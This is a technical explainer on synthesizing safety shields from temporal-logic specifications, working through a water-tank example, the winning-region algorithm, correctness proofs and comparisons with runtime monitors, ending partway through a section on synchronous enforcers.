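# Shields for reactive systems: how they are synthesized from temporal-logic specifications and what they can guarantee

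## What a shield is and where the idea came from

A shield is a small component that runs alongside a system and restricts or corrects its outputs so that the two together obey a fixed list of rules. An algorithm computes the shield from a specification, usually a formula of temporal logic, a logic for statements about how events unfold over time. The first shields, in 2015, guarded hardware designs. Since 2017, researchers have mostly applied them to reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn the most reward.

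*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) explains the idea with a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may be complicated, with car sensors, pedestrian buttons and code that adjusts the timing to the weather, but a few rules matter more than the rest. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green must not switch from one road to the other without a step in which both are red. A shield for these rules reads the controller's input and output, and alters the output only when a rule might otherwise be broken.

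### Reactive systems and their traces

The traffic-light controller is a reactive system, which means that it never terminates and that at every step it reads an input and produces an output. Hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers are typical examples. In *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, Finkbeiner distinguishes these systems from programs that read some data, compute and stop. Because a reactive system has no final answer to check, we judge its correctness by its trace, the sequence of inputs and outputs that a run produces.

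Formally, the inputs and outputs are Boolean signals, and the system is a finite-state machine with two functions, one that computes the next state from the current state and input, and one that computes the output from them. Each step of a trace is the set of signals that are true, for instance "no emergency vehicle, highway green, farm road red". A specification is a set of acceptable traces, and a system meets it if every trace it can produce, whatever the inputs, is in the set.

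Linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed for program verification in 1977, is a compact way to write such specifications. It takes ordinary propositional logic and adds operators for later steps:

- X p: p holds at the next step.
- G p: p holds at every step from now on ("always").
- F p: p holds now or at some later step ("eventually").
- p U q: q holds now or later, and p holds at every step until then.

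*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example G(r ∨ X g). The formula r is true of a trace if the signal r is on at the first step, and X g is true if g is on at the second step. So r ∨ X g is true if at least one of these holds. The G requires the same from every step onward, so whenever r is off, g must be on at the next step.

This formula is a safety property. A trace violates it when a step with r off is followed by a step with g off, and nothing that happens later can repair the violation. In general, a property is a safety property if every trace that violates it does so irreparably within a finite number of steps. The usual summary is that something bad never happens. A liveness property is one that no finite part of a trace can violate, because any finite beginning can still continue in a way that satisfies it. The standard example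 is G(request → F grant), which means that every request is eventually granted. It is a liveness property because the grant can still come however long a client has waited.

Real specifications often mix safety and liveness. Finkbeiner specifies an arbiter, a circuit that shares something like a communication bus between two clients, by requiring that it never give two grants at once and that each client's requests eventually get a grant. The first requirement is safety and the second is liveness, so the specification as a whole is neither. The difference matters for shields because a shield works by preventing the step that would violate a property, and no single step violates a liveness property. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness requirement into a safety one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) counts "every request must be answered within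 five time units" as a safety property, because it has been violated once a request has gone five units without an answer.

### From Church's problem to LTL synthesis

Shields descend from a much more ambitious project, which aimed to eliminate the need to program the system at all. The logician Alonzo Church posed the problem at a summer institute at Cornell in 1957. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) reproduces a wording in which one starts from a requirement on a circuit, expressed in a suitable logic, and must either find a circuit that satisfies it or "determine that there is no such circuit". Many authors date the problem to 1962 instead, the year of the International Congress of Mathematicians whose proceedings contain Church (1963), *Logic, arithmetic, and automata*.

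The problem is hard because the circuit must transform input into output letter by letter, as Thomas puts it in a tutorial on the subject. It has no access to later input. Suppose the specification requires the current output to equal the next input. For every input sequence, some output sequence satisfies this (the same sequence, shifted by one), but no circuit can produce it because the circuit would need the next input in advance. Such a specification is unrealizable.

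Julius Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved Church's problem in 1969 by treating it as a game. In each round the environment picks the inputs and then the system picks the outputs. The system wins if the resulting infinite sequence of inputs and outputs satisfies the specification. A winning strategy satisfies the specification whatever inputs the environment picks, so it is an implementation. Büchi and Landweber proved that an algorithm can always decide whether a solution exists, and that if one exists, some finite-state machine is a solution (restated in Rabinovich 2007, *The Church Synthesis Problem with Parameters*). Shield synthesis also uses a game against the environment, but a simpler kind called a safety game.

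An algorithm therefore existed, but nobody could use it on large problems. Specifications were written in monadic second-order logic, which quantifies over points in time and sets of those points. The time needed to turn a formula in this logic into an automaton is nonelementary in the formula's length, meaning that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds it. Finkbeiner recalls that Larry Stockmeyer called any attempt at an efficient algorithm "foredoomed" in his 1974 thesis.

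Synthesis from temporal logic took less computation, but still a lot. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed how to synthesize a reactive system from an LTL specification in time that is, in the worst case, doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The function 2^(2^n) is about 4 billion at n = 5 and about 18 quintillion at n = 6. No algorithm can avoid this worst case, because the problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete. Model checking, which tests whether a finished design satisfies a formula, needs only polynomial space, and the hardware industry adopted it.

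Typical cases are easier than the worst case, and researchers later got synthesis to work on some real components by restricting the logic or searching only for small implementations. Finkbeiner lists an arbiter for the AMBA bus (an industrial standard for communication within a chip) and a driver for an Intel ethernet controller.

But synthesis faced another obstacle, which faster algorithms do not remove. It builds the entire system from the specification, so the specification must include everything anyone wants from the system. Finkbeiner's specification of an arbiter, for example, looks reasonable but does not require that each grant follow a request. A machine that ignores its inputs and gives the grant to each client in turn forever therefore satisfies it. One could add that requirement, but would presumably then need others about waiting times, priorities, and so on. Bloem and colleagues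 observe that writing a complete specification can be as hard as implementing the design.

### A small component for a few critical properties

Roderick Bloem, Bettina Könighofer and Robert Könighofer in Graz and Chao Wang at Virginia Tech proposed synthesizing only the shield, from the handful of properties that must hold with certainty. Engineers build the complex design itself by whatever means they like. The synthesis algorithm does not analyse the inside of the design, so a controller with a million gates is no harder to shield than a small one with the same signals and rules.

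Bloem and colleagues require two things of a shield. The first is correctness, which means that the design and the shield together satisfy the properties, even if the design alone sometimes does not. Correctness alone would be trivial to achieve, because a box that always shows red to both roads obeys every rule at the crossing. The second requirement is therefore minimal interference, which means that the shield may change the design's output only when it must, and then as little as possible. The design presumably has many good qualities that nobody wrote down, such as short queues, and the shield can preserve them by leaving the design's outputs alone wherever that is safe. It is not obvious what "as little as possible" should mean, and different kinds of shield define it precisely in different ways.

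A shield should intervene "only if it must", but waiting for the violation itself would be too late. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake well before the edge, when nothing forbidden has happened yet. A shield therefore has to act at the last step from which it can still guarantee safety against every later input. Finding those steps in advance requires synthesis. A filter that compared each output with a list of forbidden outputs would miss them.

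Methods for enforcing rules on running programs already existed, but Bloem and colleagues explain why they could not use one unchanged. Fred Schneider's method halts a program when it is about to break a rule. Edit automata suppress or insert actions, and another scheme buffers actions until it has established that they are safe. A circuit must produce an output at every clock tick, so it cannot stop, add or drop a step, or wait to see what comes next.

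Bloem and colleagues had several uses in mind. The most direct is for a design too complex for model checking, where the engineers believe the critical properties hold but cannot prove it. Another is for a component bought from a third party. The buyer cannot check its source code, but a shield at the interface can still enforce the properties that the rest of the system relies on. Shields might also simplify certification, since an assessor could examine the shield instead of the design, or examine the synthesis procedure once for all shields. Such a shield also remains valid when the designers change the design behind it. Bloem and colleagues only argued for the certification use; their experiments covered benchmark circuits and lists of common properties, not certification cases. All of these uses depend on the critical properties being few and easy to write down. That is plausible for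 a crossing with two lights, but they expect it of complex systems in general and do not test it.

### From circuits to learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is also a reactive system: at each step it observes the state of its environment, picks an action and receives a reward. But it is harder to shield than a circuit. The 2015 shield relies on violations being rare, as they are in a design that mostly works, whereas an agent early in its training has to try actions whose consequences it does not know in order to learn. Even afterwards, when the agent acts on the best of its knowledge, Könighofer and colleagues note that nothing guarantees it will avoid unsafe actions.

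Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015) combined synthesis with learning in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, which appeared in the same year as the first shield but did not use the word "shield". They assumed that the designers know the LTL specification beforehand, but that the reward, such as a human operator's preferences, becomes known only while the system runs.

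Wen and colleagues' method first synthesizes a *permissive strategy*. Unlike an ordinary strategy, which gives one action for each situation, a permissive strategy gives a set of actions, and the system satisfies the specification whichever of them it takes each time. By definition, it must also include every winning strategy that needs no memory. The method then removes from the game all moves that the permissive strategy rules out. Whatever the learner does in the remaining game is correct, even when it makes mistakes during training, so the learning algorithm only has to optimize reward. Wen and colleagues used maximin-Q learning, which looks for the strategy with the highest reward against the worst behaviour of the environment.

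Whether the deletion reduces the reward the system can earn depends on the kind of specification. Every safety property has a *maximally permissive* strategy, one that includes all winning strategies, so the deletion removes none of them. Liveness properties generally have no such strategy. In a two-state example from the paper, the system earns reward for staying where it is, but the specification requires it to move on eventually. It may stay for any finite number of steps. A strategy that included all these possibilities would have to permit staying at every step, and would then permit staying forever, which violates the specification. There is also no best finite-memory strategy, because staying one more step always earns more reward.

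The experiments put two robots on a square grid, where they took turns moving. The learner's robot had to avoid a collision, and it earned 1 whenever a move left it diagonal to the other robot. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, no strategy could be worth more than 10. On a 4-by-4 grid, the learned values were 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. These match the theoretical upper bounds for positions zero, one, two and three steps from the first diagonal, so the learner had found an optimal strategy. When Wen and colleagues added a liveness requirement about visiting corners infinitely often, the learned values fell, although the robot could in principle have delayed the visits with almost no loss.

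An experiment on a 3-by-3 grid measured the effect of adding a deadline. The robot had to visit either of two corners infinitely often, and a permissive strategy led to a maximum reward of 5.74. When a counter forced a visit within a fixed number of moves, the specification became a safety property, and the reward rose to 8.09 with a limit of 4 and 9.86 with a limit of 20. A looser deadline gives the learner more freedom but also a larger game to explore, and learning time rose from about 10 seconds to 276.

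The method scaled poorly to larger games. Extracting the maximally permissive strategy took a tenth of a second on the 3-by-3 grid and 300 seconds on the 10-by-10 grid, even though the specification belonged to an easy class. Safety formulas in general have a doubly exponential worst case, but for formulas that only relate each step to the next, Wen and colleagues state a bound that is linear in the number of moves in the game and in the size of the formula. Even with a linear bound, the computation can still be slow because the game has to contain everything the learner deals with.

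Alshiekh and colleagues, including Bloem, Bettina Könighofer, Ehlers and Topcu, combined the two lines of work in a 2017 paper that appeared at a conference in 2018. They computed a separate shield from a safety specification and an environment model, a coarse finite-state description of how the agent's surroundings can behave. The shield either gives the agent a list of safe actions before it chooses (a pre-shield) or replaces an unsafe choice afterwards (a post-shield). The earlier method, by Wen and colleagues, confined learning to a game without unsafe moves. Alshiekh and colleagues objected that this method does not work with function approximation, such as using a neural network in place of a table of values, and so excludes most complex tasks. They moved the restriction into the shield, and the effort of computing it depends only on what matters for safety.

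Könighofer and colleagues place shielding within supervisory control theory, a framework from the 1980s in which a high-level controller can disable certain actions of the controllers below it. They also credit Nathan Fulton and André Platzer with related work on learning in continuous settings, which used a theorem prover instead of the games that shields use.

To build a shield, a designer must first write the specification and the environment model, then solve the game they define. The designer must then choose whether the shield intervenes before or after the system picks its output. Chance, liveness requirements and hidden information may each require a weaker guarantee or a different construction. Finally, the designer must check the environment model against the real environment, because the guarantee holds only for the model.

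## Building a shield from a specification and an environment model

Alshiekh and colleagues work through the construction on a hot-water storage tank, an example simple enough to check by hand. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in every second while the inlet valve is open, and nothing flows in while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litres flow out every second, regardless of the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each switch.

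The agent that operates the valve also tries to save energy. A heater keeps the water warm, and the agent has to learn how the heater's energy consumption depends on the water level, because nobody knows this in advance. The shield needs the rules, written as a temporal-logic formula, and the limits on the flow, written as an environment model, but no information about the heater.

### The formula

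One step of the trace lasts one second. The formula joins four requirements with "and":

```
  G(level > 0)
∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → (XX open ∧ XXX open))
```

The first line means that the tank never runs dry, and the second that it never overflows. The third means that if the valve is open at one step and closed at the next, it must stay closed for the two steps after that, so it is closed for at least three seconds. The last line is the same rule for opening.

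The construction works only for safety properties. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (Zhu, Tabajara and colleagues, 2017) uses a syntactic test in which a formula expresses a safety property if it contains no "until" after all negations have been pushed inward to stand directly in front of the basic propositions. F counts as an "until", because F p is shorthand for "true U p". The tank formula passes because its only temporal operators are G and X. A formula can fail the test and still express a safety property. Deciding in general whether a formula expresses one is PSPACE-complete, as is LTL model checking.

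### Step 1: translate the formula into a specification automaton

A specification automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a trace step by step and enters an error state when the trace violates the formula. For the tank, it has to track the valve's setting and how long the valve has been in it, counting up to three seconds. That takes six states besides the error state: open or closed, each for one second, two seconds, or three or more. After one or two seconds in a setting, the only action that avoids the error state is to keep that setting. After three or more, the valve can also be switched.

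The automaton distinguishes three ranges of water level: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99, and above 99. It enters the error state when the level is outside the middle range. The formula's limits are 0 and 100, so the automaton is stricter by one litre at each end.

A six-state automaton is easy to write by hand, but longer formulas need an algorithm. Zhu and colleagues start from the formula's *bad prefixes*, the finite traces that no continuation can repair. They negate the formula, translate the result into first-order logic over finite traces, and pass it to MONA, a tool that builds the smallest deterministic automaton accepting exactly the bad prefixes. Deleting that automaton's accepting states, along with the transitions into them, leaves the specification automaton. A trace becomes a bad prefix when it needs one of the deleted transitions.

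Kupferman and Vardi (2010), in *Model Checking of Safety Properties*, proved that a deterministic automaton for the bad prefixes of a formula of length n never needs more than about 2^(2^n) states, and that some formulas need about 2^(2^√n), up to constant factors in the exponents. One exponential comes from turning the formula into a nondeterministic automaton, whose states are sets of subformulas. The other comes from making that automaton deterministic, because each state of the new automaton is a set of states of the old one.

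Their example shows why no better translation can avoid this. It uses traces of zeros, ones and separators, with a special marker somewhere in the middle. The n bits right after the first marker must form a word that has not appeared before it. A formula whose length grows with the square of n can express this rule, but when the marker arrives, the automaton must already have recorded which n-bit words have appeared. There are 2^n such words and therefore 2^(2^n) possible records. For n = 4, that is 16 words and 65,536 records.

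Boolean formulas over state variables can describe the automaton more compactly than a list of its states. *Symbolic Solution of Emerson-Lei Games for Reactive Synthesis* (2023) gives the size of such a description as exponential in the length of the temporal-logic formula, although the number of states is still doubly exponential. The rules people want to enforce are usually far from this worst case, as the six states for the tank suggest.

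A badly written formula can delay the alarm of a monitor without affecting a shield. Kupferman and Vardi discuss G(p ∨ (X q ∧ X ¬q)), which is equivalent to G p because q cannot be both true and false at the next step. An automaton built directly from this formula may enter its error state one step after p fails, when it checks q. The shield still acts in time because step 4 finds every state from which the error has become unavoidable.

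### Step 2: write the environment model

The specification automaton alone is not enough to determine when to close the valve, because it does not rule out the level jumping from 50 litres to 100 in one second. The environment model, another finite-state machine, describes how the level can physically change. It reads pairs of an action and the resulting level.

Alshiekh and colleagues model the tank with 100 states, each covering a one-litre band. Band 3, for example, covers levels from 3 litres up to 4. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second and 0 to 1 litre flows out, so the level rises by 0 to 2 litres and the tank stays in its band or moves up one or two. When the valve is closed, the level falls by 0 to 1 litre each second, so the tank stays in its band or moves down one. The model accepts only these moves.

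The environment model must be *conservative*, meaning that it accepts everything the real environment can do. Alshiekh and colleagues define this relative to a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action determines the probabilities of the possible next states. An observer function maps each state of the MDP to a label, such as a band of water level. The environment model is a valid abstraction if it never enters its own error state on any sequence of actions and labels that the MDP can produce. It may also accept sequences that never happen. For instance, the tank model accepts an hour in which no water flows out, even if this never happens in the real tank.

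This is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. The model contains no probabilities, so the designer need not know them. It can be finite even where the MDP has infinitely many states, and it can leave out anything that does not affect safety, such as the heater. Könighofer and colleagues give the example of a delivery drone in the wind. The MDP gives a probability that the wind pushes the drone off course, whereas the model lets the environment choose either outcome. They would also leave out the temperature and the drone's destination.

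Alshiekh and colleagues add the technical condition that the model should have no accepting state from which every continuation is eventually rejected. A trace that reaches such a state cannot occur in reality, so the model should reject it immediately.

### Step 3: combine them into a game

The next step is to run both automata side by side. A state of the combined machine is a pair, such as "valve open for three seconds or more, level in band 3". Six valve states and 100 bands make 600 pairs, and two special states bring the total to the 602 that Alshiekh and colleagues report. One of these is the error state, which stands for every case where the specification automaton has failed while the model still holds.

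The other is called the *paradise state*. The game enters it when the environment does something that the model rules out, such as raising the level by ten litres in a second, and the system then wins automatically. Without this rule no shield would exist, because the environment could win from any position by making the level jump to 100. The system only has to play correctly in environments that conform to the model. In a real tank, reaching the paradise state means that the model was wrong and the guarantee no longer holds.

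The system and the environment play a safety game on the states of the combined machine. Each second, the system chooses "open" or "close", and the environment then chooses the next level. The system wins if the play never reaches the error state.

The order in which the system and the environment move matters. Könighofer and colleagues let the system choose its action before the environment responds. The formal definition by Alshiekh and colleagues has the environment move first, but they explain that an allowed action must be safe whatever the next observation is, which fits the system moving first. In the tank model, the system has to move first because each transition pairs an action with the level that follows from it. If the system already knew the next level, it could choose an action that cannot lead to that level and win because the mismatch would count as a violation of the environment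 model. For example, it would choose "close" when it knew that the level was about to rise.

### Step 4: compute the winning region

The winning region W is the set of states from which the system can avoid the error state for ever, whatever the environment does. The algorithm finds it by starting from all states except the error state and discarding those that turn out to be hopeless. Write Pre(E) for the states in which the system has some action such that every answer of the environment leads into the set E. Then:

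- W₀ is the set of all states except the error state.
- Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ ∩ Pre(Wᵢ).

Each round keeps only the states from which the system can stay in the current set for one more step. The sets can only shrink, and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round discards nothing. The remaining set is a *fixpoint*, and it is the winning region. Zhu and colleagues give these equations for a game in which the environment moves first, and note that the two choices in Pre swap order if the system moves first.

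The computation for the tank is short enough to do by hand. If the whole top band counts as too full, the first round discards 18 states. In twelve of them, the water is in the lowest or highest band, where it may stay. In the other six, such as "closed for two seconds, band 1", the valve has to keep its setting for now and the level may go out of range in the next second. The second round discards three more, such as "closed for one second, band 2", because the environment can move from there to a state that the first round discarded. The third round discards nothing, which leaves the paradise state and 579 of the 600 pairs.

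Checking every state again in every round wastes time on large games. The usual implementation works backwards from the error state and looks at each transition once:

```
for every state g:
    allowed(g) := all actions
lost  := {error}
queue := [error]

while queue is not empty:
    h := remove a state from queue
    for every transition from a state g, by action a, to h:
        delete a from allowed(g)
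        if allowed(g) is empty and g is not in lost:
            add g to lost
            add g to queue

W := all states that are not in lost
```

An action may have several transitions, one for each way the environment can respond. The search deletes the action if any of these transitions leads to a lost state, because the environment may respond that way. A state is lost when it has no actions left. Könighofer and colleagues illustrate this backward search with their drone. One cell next to a building is lost because the wind can push the drone into the wall whether it flies north or east. The lost cells then spread from there in the directions from which the wind can carry the drone into them.

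Every state enters the queue at most once, so the algorithm handles every transition at most once, and its running time is linear in the size of the game graph. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) expresses this bound as the number of states times the number of actions. Zhu and colleagues also achieve linear time, but they do so by encoding the game as a Horn formula, a kind of Boolean formula whose satisfiability can be decided in linear time. The tank game has roughly 3,000 transitions, excluding those to paradise, and Alshiekh and colleagues synthesized a shield for it in less than a second.

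Solving the game takes time linear in the size of the game, not in the length of the specification. The game may be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and its number of transitions grows exponentially with the number of input and output signals. In practice, the size of the game limits the use of shields, and several methods exist to reduce it.

### Step 5: allow the actions that stay in the winning region

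In each state, the shield allows exactly the actions for which every possible next state is in W. These are the actions left in allowed(g) at the end of the pseudocode. While the system runs, the shield tracks the current pair of valve history and level band and looks up the list of allowed actions for that pair. A pre-shield gives this list to the agent, and a post-shield checks the agent's choice against it.

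For the tank, simple arithmetic gives the important entries. If the agent opens the valve after it has been closed long enough, the valve must stay open for three seconds, with up to 2 litres flowing in each second and possibly no outflow. The highest safe level is 99 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 99 − 3 × 2 = 93 litres. If the agent closes the valve after it has been open long enough, nothing will flow in for three seconds, and up to 1 litre may flow out each second. The lowest safe level is 1 litre, so the shield forbids closing the valve when the tank holds less than 1 + 3 × 1 = 4 litres.

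The complete shield needs a row for each state of the valve. Computed with the one-litre bands, it looks like this:

| Valve so far | Bands in the winning region | "Open" allowed in bands | "Close" allowed in bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed 3 s or more | 1–98 | 1–92 | 2–98 |
| Open 1 s | 1–94 | 1–94 | none |
| Open 2 s | 1–96 | 1–96 | none |
| Open 3 s or more | 1–98 | 1–96 | 4–98 |
| Closed 1 s | 3–98 | none | 3–98 |
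| Closed 2 s | 2–98 | none | 2–98 |

Band 92 ends just below 93 litres, so the table matches the arithmetic. The table also contains behaviour that was not written into the formula. If the valve has been closed for a while and the level falls below 2 litres, the shield forces the valve open and keeps it open until the level reaches 4 litres. Between these interventions, the agent can fill and empty the tank freely.

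Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of closing the valve when the level is in band 3. This does no immediate harm, but if the outflow is at its maximum, the level drops to band 2 after one second, to band 1 after two, and below 1 litre after three. The agent cannot open the valve in time to prevent this without breaking the three-second rule. The outflow may well be smaller, which would make closing harmless, but the agent cannot know this when it chooses, so the shield forbids closing the valve.

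The limits depend on how finely the model describes the tank. If the designer used ten bands of 10 litres instead, the game would shrink from 602 states to 62, and the model would still be conservative. But 51 and 59 litres would fall in the same band, so the model would have to allow for the possibility that one second with the valve open might raise the water into the next band, and three seconds might raise it three bands. The same steps as before would then produce a shield that forbids opening the valve at 60 litres or more and closing it below 40. This shield would keep the tank just as safe but leave the agent far less room to save energy.

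The specification also adds to the shield's size, because each shield state pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the environment model. If the tank had no rule about the valve, the specification automaton would need only one state besides the error state, and the game would have 102 states instead of 602. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that one non-error state is enough for any rule that only restricts what may be true at each single moment.

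### Why the shield is correct

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield always leaves the agent at least one action, permits no violation while the environment conforms to the model, and forbids actions only when necessary. All three results assume that the starting state is in W.

*The shield never runs out of allowed actions.* The algorithm discards any state with no action that keeps every possible next state in W, so every state left in W has at least one allowed action. Whichever one the agent takes, the next state is also in W, so by induction the agent has an allowed action at every step.

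*No violation occurs while the model holds.* By the same induction, the play never leaves W. The valve part of each state is the state of the specification automaton on the actual trace, so if the trace violated the formula, that automaton would be in its error state. If the model still held at that moment, the game would be in its own error state, which is not in W. The environment must therefore have already broken the model, putting the game in paradise.

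*The shield forbids an action only if some environment that fits the model could then force a violation.* If the shield forbids an action, the environment can answer with a move to a state outside W. The algorithm discarded that state in some round k because, for every action the system could take there, the environment could answer with a move to the error state or to a state discarded in an earlier round. The environment can keep making such moves. The round number falls with every step, so the play reaches the error state after at most k steps, whatever the system does. All these moves fit the model, because a move that broke it would lead to paradise, which is in W.

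A real tank does not choose its outflow to cause trouble, so Alshiekh and colleagues state the result in terms of probability. They construct an MDP in which every move that the model permits is equally likely. This MDP fits the model, and the shield cannot distinguish it from the true one. In this MDP, a forbidden action leads to a violation of the specification with nonzero probability, whatever the agent does next. In the tank example, each second with the valve closed would lower the level by one band with probability one half, so closing the valve in band 3 would lead to a violation with probability one eighth.

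The shield's interference is minimal relative to the model. It restricts the agent only as much as necessary to guarantee safety in every environment the model covers, not just the true one. Even if the real outflow never exceeds half a litre per second, which would make closing at 3 litres safe, the shield will still forbid it. The designer has to tighten the model to remove such restrictions.

### Why there is one most permissive shield

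For safety properties, no other safe shield would suit the agent better than the one from step 5, because it allows every action that any safe shield allows. To see why, suppose two shields both guarantee safety, and merge them into one that allows an action whenever either of them does. Every action that either shield allows must lead to states in W, since the environment could force a violation from any other state. So the merged shield also stays in W forever, which is all that a safety property requires. Merging all safe shields in this way produces the shield from step 5.

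*Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (2023) expresses this as a single rule that forbids the system's moves from inside the winning region to outside it. The rule captures all winning strategies. It needs no memory beyond the current state of the game, because whether a move is safe depends only on where it can lead.

The argument does not apply to liveness properties such as the one in the two-state example of Wen and colleagues, because one cannot tell from any single state whether the system will repeat a harmless move forever. They note that even for safety properties, where the strategy is unique, the machine that implements it is not, since one can write the same strategy as a larger machine that remembers irrelevant facts.

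### When no shield exists

The algorithm always terminates, but it may discard the starting state. The specification is then *unrealizable* under the model, and no shield can guarantee it from that state. Zhu and colleagues check for this after each round, so the computation can stop as soon as the starting state is discarded. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) likewise states that any LTL formula is realizable exactly when the initial state of its game is winning.

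Sometimes the only problem is the initial state. For example, a tank that starts in band 2 with a valve that closed one second ago is outside the winning region, but waiting for the water to rise before switching on the shield would solve this. If the winning region contains nothing except paradise, no initial state will work.

This happens to the water tank if each setting has to last for 50 seconds instead of three. Opening the valve could then add 50 × 2 = 100 litres, which is too much at any level. Keeping it closed forever would empty the tank, and keeping it open forever would make the tank overflow. A designer might not notice the conflict, because each rule looks reasonable by itself. The algorithm would discard all the pairs. The order in which it discarded them would give the designer a counterexample, showing how the environment can respond to every action so that a rule is eventually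 violated.

When no safe action exists, the designer can weaken the safety requirements, which Könighofer and colleagues call the practical solution if the application permits it. Here that could mean a shorter holding time or tolerating a small probability of violation.

The designer can also strengthen the assumptions about the environment. If the inflow through the open valve were never more than 1 litre per second, 50 seconds could add at most 50 litres. The shield could then allow the valve to open at levels up to 49 litres and close at levels from 51, and the winning region would no longer be empty. But the algorithm does not check this assumption, so the designer needs a reason to believe it, such as a narrower inlet pipe. A model that no real tank satisfies would make every specification realizable, because the first real observation would send the game to paradise, where the shield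 allows everything.

The designer can also give the system more control. Suppose the tank had a drain that removed 2 litres per second and could open and close at any time. The shield could then open the drain whenever the level came close to 99 litres, and the 50-second rule for the inlet valve would no longer be a problem. This adds an action to the game without changing the rules, but it requires buying and installing a drain.

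## Choosing between a shield and another safeguard at run time

A car driving towards a cliff shows how shields differ from other run-time safeguards. The car moves along a row of cells. At every step its controller chooses to accelerate, hold its speed or brake, which changes the speed by +1, 0 or −1, and the car then moves as many cells as its new speed. At distance 1 the car is on the last solid cell, and at distance 0 or less it has gone over the edge.

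At speed 4, full braking moves the car 3 cells, then 2, then 1, and then it stops. The car travels 6 cells in total, so it has to start braking at a distance of 7 or more. From speed v, it travels v(v − 1)/2 cells while braking. The winning region, the set of states from which the controller can stay safe forever, therefore contains every state with a distance of at least 1 + v(v − 1)/2.

At speed 4, a shield allows the car to accelerate only if it is at least 16 cells from the edge, because the car then moves 5 cells and must still be at least 11 cells away at speed 5. The shield allows holding speed from 11 cells and braking from 7, so between 7 and 10 cells the car can only brake.

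A monitor that only checks whether the next step would take the car over the edge can raise the alarm too late. Suppose the car is at distance 9 with speed 4, and the controller chooses to hold that speed. The monitor lets the car move to distance 5 and then to distance 1, since neither step violates anything. At distance 1 it raises the alarm, but even if the car brakes, it moves 3 cells in the next step and goes over the edge. The shield would have forced the car to brake at distance 9, and the car would have stopped at distance 3.

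### Halting, editing and buffering

Much of the theory of run-time enforcement comes from computer security, where the system under control is a program. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) models mechanisms that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy as *security automata*. Its simplest example forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton for this policy needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". If the program attempts a step for which the automaton has no transition, the mechanism stops the program.

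Schneider proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. They have no information about future steps, so they must reject a bad execution after finitely many steps and cannot allow a bad beginning on the chance that the program will make up for it later. In one of his examples, a shop takes payment and must then deliver. A security automaton can stop the shop from doing anything else after taking the money, but it cannot make the shop deliver, so a shop that stops running altogether still complies with the policy.

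Some safety properties also cannot be enforced by halting the program. Schneider considers a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a fixed number of seconds. The deadline makes this a safety property, but it can still pass after the program stops. If the rule counts execution steps instead of seconds, halting does enforce it.

The car has the same problem as the rule about seconds. Halting the controller at distance 1 leaves the car moving at speed 4. Halting would work if the brakes came on automatically when the controller stopped, but the monitor would still have to halt the controller at distance 7 or earlier, and somebody would have to compute that distance.

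Edit automata, described in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005), have more options because they can suppress actions the program attempts and insert actions on its behalf. An edit automaton can therefore hold back a series of actions while the program runs as if they had happened, then release them all once the series is known to be legal. Databases treat transactions in a similar way.

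This allows edit automata to enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An infinite execution satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties. One example requires a program that takes any action to eventually perform an audit. The monitor withholds every action until the audit comes, then releases them together. If the audit never comes, none of the program's actions take effect, and the resulting empty execution satisfies the rule.

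The rule that every opened resource must eventually be closed is not a renewal property if there are at least two resources. A program can always open the next resource before closing the last, so no finite prefix of its run satisfies the rule, even though the program eventually closes every resource. The monitor could therefore never release the actions.

*What can you Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) examines which properties monitors can detect and which they can enforce. One example is the property "either p is always true or q is eventually true". An enforcer that buffers events could release them immediately while p holds. Once p fails, it would have to store events until q occurs. Later enforcers, such as those in *Bounded-Memory Runtime Enforcement* (Shankar, Rollet and colleagues), both delay and suppress events.

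All these techniques assume that the environment waits while the monitor decides. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge this limit. A monitor cannot pretend to send an email and then use the reply to decide whether to send it. It also cannot postpone an action whose effect depends on when it happens, and nearly every output of a reactive system is such an action. If the monitor withholds the car's next command, the car travels another 4 cells without one. If it inserts three braking commands before the controller's next command, that command is three steps late.

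A post-shield can only replace one output with another within the same step, so one can regard it as an edit automaton that must always suppress and insert in pairs. This makes shields harder to combine than security monitors that halt the system. Schneider points out that several such monitors run in tandem enforce all their policies, because halting satisfies every one of them. Suppose a second shield keeps the car at speed 3 or more because a lorry is close behind. Each shield works alone, but at distance 6 and speed 3 the first allows only braking and the second forbids it. A designer has to synthesize one shield for both rules, and the algorithm would then report that the rules conflict.

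### Enforcers that edit inputs as well as outputs

In *Runtime enforcement of reactive systems using synchronous enforcers* (2016), Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues adapted run-time enforcement to programs that react at every clock tick. At each tick, their enforcer reads the input from the environment, changes it if necessary, and runs the program on the result. It then checks the program's output and changes that if necessary.

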